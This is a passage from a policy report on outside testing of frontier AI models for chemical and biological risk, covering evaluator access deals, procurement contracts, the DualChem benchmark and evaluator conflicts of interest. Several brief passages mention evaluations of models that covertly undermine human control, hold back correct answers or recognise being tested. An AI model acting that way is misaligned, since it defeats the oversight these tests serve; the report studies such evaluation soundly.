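Four of these arrangements show how much the terms vary. The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

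| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
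| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, with relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it gives for them |
| Transluce, OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their full reasoning and records of past tests | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

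Only SecureBio's work is specifically about chemical and biological risk, and SecureBio has the least access of the four.

### Which model, and how early

In its first year, the UK institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It could roughly predict which models those would be from the computing power used to train them. Its staff knew that this approach could miss other dangerous systems, such as a smaller model trained mainly on biological data.

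AISI also wanted to test the same model several times. It might test during training, once the model had overtaken earlier ones, and again after release if the developer added a tool such as web search. It might also retest when outsiders found a new way to improve the model's performance. Such changes can matter a great deal in biology. Testers who ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 without its sequence software would have underestimated its abilities.

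Developers have reasons to prefer a single test of the finished model. Each extra round takes up their engineers' time, and sharing an unfinished model reveals what the company plans to sell. But testers who have to wait for the finished model may get it just before release, when a bad result is hardest to act on.

The UK institute was considering a compromise in which testers would do most of their work on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar to the released one. Its staff said they did not yet know how to define "similar". A weak score on a proxy can look reassuring when the released model might have scored higher, as with the early version of o1 in 2024. An agreement could reduce this risk by reserving a few days for testers to repeat a sample of their work on the final version.

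Testers also need time to check and report their results. Including this, even the automated tests at the start of the UK institute's staged plan take one to two weeks, so a developer that offers two weeks of access probably leaves time for little else. To save time, the institute writes up its methods and drafts its report before it receives a model.

### Safeguards, reasoning and contact with staff

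When a model refuses a dangerous question, testers learn little about what information it could provide. AISI therefore asked for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful instructions, as well as the version the public would use. It also wanted to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further through a service run by the developer.

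Access to both the helpful-only model and the public model lets testers tell whether the public model is unable to answer a hazardous question or is refusing to. If the helpful-only model answers well and the public model refuses, the public's safety depends on that refusal being hard to get around. If neither model can answer, the safeguards matter less for now.

A helpful-only model is one of the most dangerous things a developer could lose. The institute's staff accepted that testing could itself produce systems that are riskier than the original and need stronger protection. Further training through the developer's own service is a reasonable answer to part of this worry, because testers can adapt the model without holding a copy.

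Testers have more recently begun to negotiate access to models' reasoning. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, in text known as the chain of thought. This text could help a chem-bio tester tell whether a model gave a wrong answer by mistake or held back the right one, and whether it recognised that it was being tested. The UK institute's 2024 list did not mention it, probably because such models had only just appeared. Developers have reason to guard the chain of thought, since a rival could use it to train a competing model. But OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce read the raw chain of thought of the models in its pilot, and Apollo will get the reasoning from training runs where it is available.

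Companies still withhold some information from their most trusted evaluators. METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News. Outsiders will find it hard to check that promise. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem by allowing Transluce to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

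Testers also need to talk to the people who built the model. AISI wanted regular technical discussions before and during a test, in which the developer's staff would explain how to get the best out of the model, which safeguards they planned to use and what their own tests had found. OpenAI restricts such contact in its new programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

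Her criticism matters most for investigations of how a company behaves. Someone testing a model's knowledge of virology probably doesn't need Slack access, but would lose a lot without help from the engineers who know how to prompt the model and the biologists who wrote the company's own tests.

Testers, too, need to protect their questions. The UK institute wanted guarantees that developers would not log them, because a developer could use them to train its next model to do well on the tests.

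### Results, publication and serious findings

Publication is one of the hardest terms to settle. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that disputes arise because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

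Anthropic's second reason for confidentiality is that some of the evidence could help malicious actors. The two reasons call for different treatment. Omitting a hazardous laboratory detail from a report protects the public. If the report leaves out how much effort testers put into elicitation, that might protect the company's methods, but readers can't judge the result.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

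Anthropic says its partnership with SecureBio is at an early stage and that it will consider giving the group more access and more freedom to publish. But the danger of leaking a hazardous detail does not seem enough to justify the current rule, which gives Anthropic the right to approve the whole report and so lets it block conclusions that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic could instead require SecureBio to remove hazardous details, as it can with METR, and let the group publish everything else.

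OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a different weakness. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce cannot publish any results about it. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

Developers working with governments also want to know what the testers found and how they found it. AISI was still working out how much of its method to reveal, and how to tell a company about a finding that might affect national security. Developers need to know about a problem to fix it, but an institute that hands over all its test questions has to write new ones. The public learns even less than developers do, and by November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

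The published terms do least to address a serious finding, which would be the hardest test of these arrangements. Neither institute has announced an agreement that lets it delay or block a release, so the developer decides how to respond. AISI thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and wanted time to report its findings before release so that the developer could act on them. CAISI refers to "voluntary product improvements".

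An agreement could still set some of the procedure in advance, such as whom the testers call, how quickly the company must reply and which other agencies the testers can tell. In Transluce's pilot, for example, disputes about access and redactions can go from a contact at OpenAI to its executives and then to the board committee. Since October 2026, companies have also faced some pressure to report problems themselves. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. That requirement may not cover a worrying score on a private biology test.

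### When another government objects

The developer's consent may not be enough to give an institute access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US had reviewed them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing in Britain for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

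The UK institute said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, one of the models in question (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

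The US government dropped its request in October. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

His caution is justified, because even a US review that ended in approval could leave the British testers only a few days before release. The UK institute has been running biology tests since its first year, and every model it misses makes it harder to tell how quickly the models are improving. No contract with a company can fully solve this, because the company will usually defer to its own government. The two governments would have to agree that a US review and a British test can happen at the same time.

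### Outside testing of chemical and biological risk in 2026

Mythos 5.1 is another example of how little the public may learn about outside testing of a particular model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent critique of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's chemical and biological risk, found that the company had disclosed no third-party assessment of its non-public evidence. The reviewers thought one was needed because Anthropic's judgement rested largely on subjective evidence and the company was less confident in that judgement than before. They wanted at least one outsider to see all the non-public data behind the judgement, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

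The UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. The US centre may have tested the model but was no longer publishing reports. The public therefore has no account of who outside Anthropic tested the model's chemical and biological abilities, how long they had or which version they used.

The reviewers' preferred example was SecureBio's pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. In mid-October, SecureBio was still reviewing the same subject in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Such a review can find gaps in a company's evidence and reasoning, but it does not involve running new tests on the model and comes too late to influence decisions the company has already made.

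OpenAI's new programme does not yet offer an equivalent. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the firms' projects, none of which is about chemical or biological risk. Apollo will study covert behaviour by models, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests.

### What companies have to allow

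The European Commission has the strongest powers of access. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 has allowed the Commission to demand access to a model to check whether its provider is obeying the law or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can get access through the model's API or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation confirms a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

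Providers of the most powerful models must also test them and deal with what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act's introductory text lists chemical and biological risks among these, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. The providers run these tests themselves, and the Act does not require them to submit each new model to the AI Office before release. It also does not mention helpful-only versions, although the phrase "other technical means" might be broad enough to include them.

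Illinois's law relies on an annual audit. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described the Illinois bill as combining published safety protocols for the most severe risks with a yearly third-party audit. An auditor can check, without testing a model, whether a company followed its own protocol for biological risk. Because companies now release several models a year, an annual audit may come months after the release of the model that most needed attention.

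Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Signatories agree to have internal controls that cover biosecurity and chemical threats, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the reports. The accord sets no technical standards for what the auditor must test and names no auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. A company could comply by letting an auditor check its biology filters, without letting anyone measure the model's knowledge of biology with those filters off.

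The embedded-evaluator pledges go further than the accord on access, but like the accord they have no legal force, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised outside chem-bio testing of every model. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what Anthropic promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and considers their projects valuable, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. Both companies still choose their evaluators, and the standards for access and reporting remain unsettled, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

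Voluntary agreements and legal powers to require access could work well together. Voluntary agreements allow testing before release, when a developer can still change the model easily, and let experienced testers work closely with its engineers. A legal power is most useful when a company refuses access or when a government needs to examine a model again after release. No UK or US law currently backs the institutes' agreements with such a power.

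### Testing without an agreement

Testers need nobody's permission to examine an open-weight model. They can train it further and read its full reasoning on their own computers, which in some ways is better access than an institute gets from a cooperating developer. The developer also never sees the testers' questions, which solves the logging problem. Governments have studied Chinese models this way. Besides the joint cyber test of Kimi K3, the US centre has published an evaluation of DeepSeek.

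But testers do this work after the model is public. If they find that it gives dangerous biological help, the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for the most capable open-weight models, but voluntary agreements do not reliably cover them. The five companies known to have US testing agreements in May 2026 did not include Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models and signed the White House Accord, or Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. Under the EU's AI Act, open-source models lose most of their exemptions if they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore investigate such a model if it is available in Europe, but would have much more trouble removing it from circulation.

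A closed model from an uncooperative developer is harder to test. Testers can buy access like any other customer, which is enough to check safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a start-up that tracks 17 indicators of risk in leading models, tests protections against chemical and biological misuse. According to the article, the company says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. But customers usually cannot switch the safeguards off, so they may learn only how well a model refuses.

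Outside evaluators may also break the provider's terms of use by trying to get past its protections, and lose their accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends safe harbours to protect evaluators who do such work responsibly. When a government institute tests a foreign company's closed model, every question it sends goes to that company's servers. The institute can reasonably send general questions about laboratory methods. It should not send its most sensitive questions, which could show the company, and perhaps a foreign government, which weapons scenarios the institute worries about most.

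## Commissioning companies, non-profits and universities

The British, American and European bodies all pay outsiders for some of the work of testing models, such as writing questions, recruiting experts and helping with uplift studies. Because they spend public money, they usually publish the supplier's name and the value of the contract, but the finished tests mostly stay private.

### Deciding what to buy

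An institute first has to decide which ability it wants to measure. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the US centre to start with the most harmful outcomes, above all pandemics, then identify the abilities that would make them easier to cause, and only then develop tests.

An institute that skips the first two steps will probably get whatever its supplier finds easiest to write. If it orders 200 questions about yeast, it will mostly get textbook questions, which any recent model can answer. If it first works out that beginners usually fail because they can't tell why a culture has died, it can order 200 questions about that and explain what a useful answer looks like.

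Institutes may need to commission chemistry and biology tests separately. In *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant points out that a pathogen can spread by itself, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. Chemistry tests may therefore need to cover scale in more detail.

Institutes also need to know who could do the work. NIST published a notice to find possible suppliers before an expected purchase of software engineering tests. Institutes need their own specialists too, to judge whether a test is any good. NIST has advertised for people to design and run evaluations of specialised biological models, using a hiring authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

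### What the UK institute bought

The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles its contracts. Four contracts from 2024 and 2025 paid for chem-bio tests or for outside evaluations more generally.

| Awarded | Supplier | Value | How DSIT chose it | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Direct award | Biology tests in which the model can use tools |
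| 2 July 2024 | Deloitte | £400,000 | Bids from registered suppliers, four received | Automated benchmarks |
| 21 October 2024 | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | From a list of registered suppliers | Running a fund for outside evaluations |
| 10 February 2025 | Deloitte | £950,000 | Open competition, three bids | Questions, marking guides, expert baselines and grading, help with uplift studies |

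The contract with FutureHouse, in San Francisco, was the shortest, running for eight weeks from 5 February to 1 April. DSIT (2024) described the work in a single sentence. A direct award makes sense when the buyer is in a hurry and few suppliers could do the job, and both were probably true for an institute that had existed for two months. But no other group had a chance to offer a better or cheaper test, and outsiders cannot judge whether the price was fair.

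DSIT used a "dynamic purchasing system" for the July 2024 contract, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). This is a register of suppliers that lets the department invite bids without a public notice. DSIT asked for benchmarks covering "the full range of relevant ChemBio LLM capabilities", which is a broad scope for £400,000, and it sought further work six weeks later.

DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids from anyone, with a deadline of 13 September 2024. The contract would last 12 months, with a possible six-month extension. DSIT wanted help with checking the automated grader against human experts, with uplift studies, and with "compliance" tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests. It also said that all the institute's biological research would be based on peaceful applications.

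Deloitte won this contract too, nearly six months after DSIT advertised it. The award, in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), is titled "LLM Benchmarking (Chem)", but it has the same procurement number as the August tender and also covers biology. Anyone who adds up DSIT's spending from the titles could mistake it for a separate contract and count the £950,000 twice. The three chem-bio contracts total about £1.59 million.

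Deloitte expected to subcontract 9% of the work, or about £85,500, for laboratory studies. That would not pay for much of a trial, which fits DSIT's description of the work as support for the institute's own uplift studies.

The award notice gives price as the only criterion for choosing the winner, but this is probably a simplification, since the original tender referred to further criteria in documents for bidders. Price alone would be a poor basis for buying a test, because non-specialists would struggle to tell a cheap set of bad questions from a good set.

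DSIT did not divide either Deloitte contract into lots that different suppliers could win separately, so a small group of virologists, for example, could not bid to write only the virology questions. One large contract is easier to manage, but it gives consultancies that can hire specialists an advantage over the specialists themselves.

The fund was a way to reach smaller groups. DSIT (2025) hired Smarter Society, a small or medium-sized firm, to administer it, because the institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The fund covered dangerous abilities in general, and DSIT did not say what share was for chemistry and biology or name the groups that would receive the money. DSIT published the award on 9 October 2025, almost a year after making it and six months after the contract was due to end.

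### American ordering agreements

NIST wanted suppliers ready before it knew exactly which tests it would need. Its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) offered several "basic ordering agreements", each lasting a year with four possible one-year extensions. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page in a commercial database of government contracts, explains that agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know their requirements, quantities or prices. The agency and supplier first settle the general terms, and the agency then places separate task orders, though a supplier may never receive one.

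NIST amended the tender four times to answer bidders' questions, change the statement of work and extend the deadline to 17 June 2025. It also warned that it had not yet obtained the approvals it needed under a cost-cutting order from President Trump. If NIST cancelled the tender, bidders would have to cover the cost of their proposals, a bigger risk for a small non-profit than for Deloitte.

On 14 August 2025, NIST signed agreements with Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. It set a total ceiling of $3 million, an average of $600,000 a year if the agreements run for all five years. On 17 October 2025, SecureBio received a task order for $331,800, about 11% of the ceiling.

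Signature Science (2025), a scientific consulting firm, offers laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming by chemical and biological threat experts. NIST has five such suppliers, so it can choose one whose skills suit a particular order. It could also give two the same high-stakes job and compare the results. NIST can place new orders without a full competition each time, which matters when models change every few months.

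### DualChem, a test built with Scale AI

The US centre, by contrast, developed a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) announced in February 2025.

In a purchase, the government specifies what it wants, pays for it and can reject poor work. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and a company do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but US law does not let it pay the company. The company needs another reason to take part, such as publicity, rights to the results, or a better understanding of what the government may later want to buy. The government saves money but cannot withhold payment, which is a buyer's main means of control.

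In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company contributed its experience in building evaluations and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together. The government chose chemistry as the subject of the benchmark, DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026, about 20 months after the partnership began.

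DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale says earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an older chemical safety test, ChemSafetyBench, has more than 30,000 samples. DualChem is much smaller, but ambiguous questions need more expert attention.

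Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 leading models. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models also differed significantly from experts in assessing how serious a question's potential for harm was. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it answered in most cases.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often when the reverse was true. She found no such pattern. This seems the most useful result because it suggests that the models were not acting on their own assessment of risk, which a developer might fix without removing any knowledge of chemistry.

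The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is unclear whether 67% matches an expert's score or is far below it. It also doesn't report how closely the experts agreed with one another about severity. If chemists often rate the same question differently, a model that disagrees with their average rating may not be making much of a mistake.

Sehwag also said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. As Scale describes it, DualChem tests models without novice participants, so it cannot measure that uplift directly.

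Scale supplied all these figures itself. The questions are private so that models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outside chemists from checking the test. The US centre could address some of these doubts by publishing its own short account of the method, including a human baseline.

### The European consortium

The EU AI Office has sought a broader service. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May 2025 that the European Commission had opened a public tender for help with assessing AI risks. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. Bids were due by 25 August, and the Digital Europe Programme is providing the money, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

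The Commission divided the work into six lots. Five cover different kinds of risk, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The sixth is for software and infrastructure to run tests.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, as it announced on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

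The contract lasts three years, but neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio gave its value. An equal split of the €9.08 million would be about €1.5 million per lot. The Commission varied the scope of tasks between lots, so the CBRN contract could be worth much more or less.

Under the European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors first organise workshops with the AI Office to agree on risk scenarios and thresholds. They then build tests that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies as needed, and it gets regular briefings on new models and methods.

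As part of this work, SecureBio will adapt existing biology tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also check the tests' quality, collect scores from human experts, and build software that makes the tests easier to run (SecureBio, 2026).

The Commission is therefore paying outsiders to help define the danger as well as measure it. That is sensible for an office with few weapons specialists, but a mistake in the workshops would carry over into the thresholds, the tests and the results. Such a mistake could also have more serious consequences than in Britain or the US, because the Commission can fine a company or restrict its model. A company facing a fine would have good reason to challenge the contractors' methods, so the Commission needs to be able to defend them itself.

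The tender may have attracted few bidders. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it as an example of funding that AI safety organisations miss. Dividing the work into lots makes it easier for specialists to compete, but some groups still work on more than one lot. FAR.AI, for example, is also a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation lot.

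Universities have joined projects led by others, such as Scale and SecureBio's computer-based uplift study, but none is a named supplier in the British, American or European contracts.

### Writing the contract and checking the work

Deloitte's £950,000 contract is a reasonable model for specifying what a supplier should deliver. The institute asked for questions or tasks, marking guides, scores from human experts and expert grading, and promised detailed guidance on each. A buyer would also want to specify how many experts answer each question and who owns the results. Ownership matters particularly when the supplier also sells tests to developers. If it can resell the same questions, a developer may have practised on them before the government tests its model.

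Buyers should check a supplier before sharing anything sensitive with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which is industry guidance, says outside evaluators need sound methods and expertise in the hazard, and must show they can protect confidential material before they receive it. Buyers should also ask who else the supplier works for.

The institute then has to find out whether the finished test is any good. Suppose it ordered 200 questions about yeast and 20 contain mistakes. If its own biologist checks 10 questions chosen at random, she has about a one in three chance of finding no mistakes. If she checks 40, the chance is below 1%. The institute can also run the test on an old, weak model and a new, strong one. If both get the same score, the test probably won't help the institute track progress.

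Someone should also check the institute's own methods, because a supplier can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a misleading test if the institute asked for the wrong thing. DSIT (2025) published a notice for a commissioned review of how the UK institute assesses risk.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), the RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer reveal much about the newest models. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risk.

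They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a simple version of the theory, the information a question provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a model answers correctly. This value is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance, so the easier question provides less than a tenth as much information.

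A contract should therefore pay for replacing questions as well as writing them. The American agreements and the European contract suit this better than a single eight-week purchase, because the buyer can order harder questions once models can answer the existing ones. The buyer should still keep some of the old questions so it can compare new models with earlier ones.

### What developers buy from outside evaluators

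Developers hire many of the same groups. The Frontier Model Forum sorts this work by its purpose: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

In confirmation, evaluators check the developer's own tests. They may rerun some, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a capability threshold. They may instead examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for instance, might measure general microbiology knowledge more than the ability to make a weapon. Or they may review how the developer reasoned from the results to its conclusion about safety, as SecureBio did with Anthropic's risk report.

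Each kind of check has limits. Rerunning a test can uncover a scoring error or show that a small change to the prompt changes the result, but it takes time and computing power, and the developer may refuse to share a method that reveals trade secrets. A reviewer who reads only the test's design will miss bugs in the software. Someone reviewing the developer's reasoning depends on documents, which may describe safeguards as planned rather than as they work in practice.

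When the purpose is robustness, evaluators choose their own methods or try to defeat the safeguards. This comes closest to a separate second test, which is most likely to catch a developer's mistakes. When the purpose is supplementation, the developer brings in outside expertise or extra staff for its own assessment. For example, a biologist might help write the developer's questions without being asked whether its conclusions are right.

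These distinctions are useful because a developer could describe all of this work as "third-party testing". A company that hired outside biologists to write questions can truthfully say that outside experts took part, even if nobody outside the company has checked its conclusion. The Forum says a company's own staff can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. This blurs the term further, because such a team, though it may be useful, isn't a third party.

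The Forum's report describes what its member companies do or have considered, and it leaves developers to decide when to involve outsiders and how much to let them examine. The report acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce and that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It says people who repeat a developer's tests should be independent of the model's development, but it has no rule about evaluators that sell the same developer other services.

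### Who else pays the evaluators

SecureBio works for both governments and AI developers, which complicates its relationships with them. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's work in 2025, reports contracts with the US centre and the EU AI Office. It also describes licensing tests to several leading developers and assessing models for them before release. SecureBio gave developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what their models learned. It received grants from what the review calls the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum, and a long-term grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

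There is no public evidence that any of this has influenced SecureBio's findings, and Mueller and Donoughe are unusually open about all of this. But SecureBio now helps the Commission assess companies that are, or could become, SecureBio's customers, and it might lose a customer if its findings lead to a fine.

SecureBio may also end up testing its own work. Suppose a developer uses SecureBio's list to filter dangerous topics out of its training data, and SecureBio then tests the model. If SecureBio's biologists left a topic off the list, they may also leave it out of the test, so the model could pass while still containing dangerous knowledge. Honest evaluators can make this mistake, and disclosing who paid them would not prevent it.

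Scale has a larger commercial interest in AI companies, since they are its main customers. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own advanced models, bought a 49% stake in Scale. Scale now decides how models score on a test it built with the US government. DualChem questions could also be less secret than they seem if the same experts write training data for developers, because similar problems could appear in both.

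Scale's published results do not suggest that it goes easy on the developers that buy its data. DualChem found models answering questions they had recognised as risky. *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that nearly 90% of participants in Scale's joint uplift study found no meaningful barrier to getting dual-use information, despite the models' safeguards.

Evaluators can also gain from alarming results, which create demand for more tests, filters and advice. Paid evaluators may therefore not always favour the developer, because their incentives depend on what they sell and who is likely to buy it next.

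Academics may have a conflict of interest even if they receive no money. Those who rely on a developer for a version of its model without safeguards may soften their criticism because they will need access again for their next study. Developers are also likely future employers for people in this field. A university that joins a study led by a company such as Scale may also have to rely on that company's relationship with the developer.

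### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to disclose their clients, the services they sell them and roughly what share of their income comes from them. Mueller and Donoughe already disclose most of the services, though not the clients or amounts. Some contracts may forbid even this, and knowing that an evaluator gets 30% of its income from developers doesn't tell a reader whether that changed a result. But governments could require disclosure as a condition of bidding, at almost no cost, and would then at least know when to get a second opinion.

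The stricter rule that nobody should audit a developer after working for it might exclude most of the people qualified to test for chemical and biological risk. Signature Science, for example, describes its red-teaming as a collaboration with developers. A narrower rule, which might be more practical, would bar a supplier from testing a model for the government only if the supplier had helped filter that model's training data. The Commission would have to consider this carefully for SecureBio, whose filtering work has gone into several leading models.

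Larger evaluators could assign different staff to developers and governments. Law firms and accountants do something similar, but it is harder for a small non-profit, which may need the same few virologists for both.

Governments could also pay for more of the testing themselves. Evaluators would then depend less on developers but more on public budgets, which can change quickly. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that the Trump administration's proposed cuts to NIST and the US centre threaten the government's expertise. An evaluator with only one government client may also be reluctant to contradict it.

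Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards in advanced models. The government would define the safety outcomes, and standards from NIST or the US centre would support the audits. A licence could include rules about an auditor's other clients, and an auditor that broke those rules could lose its licence. But licensing needs standards that don't exist yet, and it could shrink an already small group of evaluators. If developers could choose among the licensed auditors, they would also have a reason to pick the most lenient.

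*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers could tell a brief review from a thorough one. This would make it harder for a company to get credit for a superficial check. But thorough audits would need non-public information, which developers have so far been reluctant to share with biology evaluators.

Academics need a different remedy, because disclosing their funding does not make them less dependent on developers for access. The legal safe harbours that the California report recommended could protect researchers who test a public model, but would not give them a version without safeguards. A government institute could help by including university partners in its own access agreements, so that researchers who published an unwelcome result would not have to ask the developer for access again. Developers may resist this because each extra partner adds to the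 risk that a dangerous model will leak.

For the few tests that could trigger stronger safeguards or legal action, a government could hire two suppliers with different clients and have them work separately. This would cost more, but the government wouldn't need to find an evaluator with no conflicts of interest. NIST could already do this through its agreements with five suppliers.

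## Protecting sensitive questions, results and test environments

Hiring a second supplier to repeat a test gives a second group of people the government's questions. This hardly matters for most AI tests, but when the questions concern chemical or biological weapons, it may be a good reason not to hire the second supplier. The same problem arises whenever an institute wants to show its work to a developer, another government or the public.

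### Why these tests are hard to share

Questions and answers about weapons can be information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. The marking guide is often more sensitive than the question, because it contains the correct answer. Even a report without instructions might draw someone's attention to a method they had not considered. Biosecurity specialists call this an attention hazard.

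Governments also classify some of the knowledge that would make a test realistic. Bengio and colleagues note that this is especially true of data on how states use AI. An outside group writing questions about a state weapons programme therefore has to guess at some details, and the officials who know the facts cannot correct its mistakes.

Publishing questions can ruin them as a test, since developers train models on text from the web. Suppose a model would normally answer half the questions in a 200-question set about yeast correctly, but saw 40 of them, with the answers, in training. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, for a score of 60%. Testers could check for this by asking 100 new questions of the same difficulty, on which the model should score about 50%. But with so few questions, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 12 points. To be confident, they would need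 several hundred new questions written by specialists.

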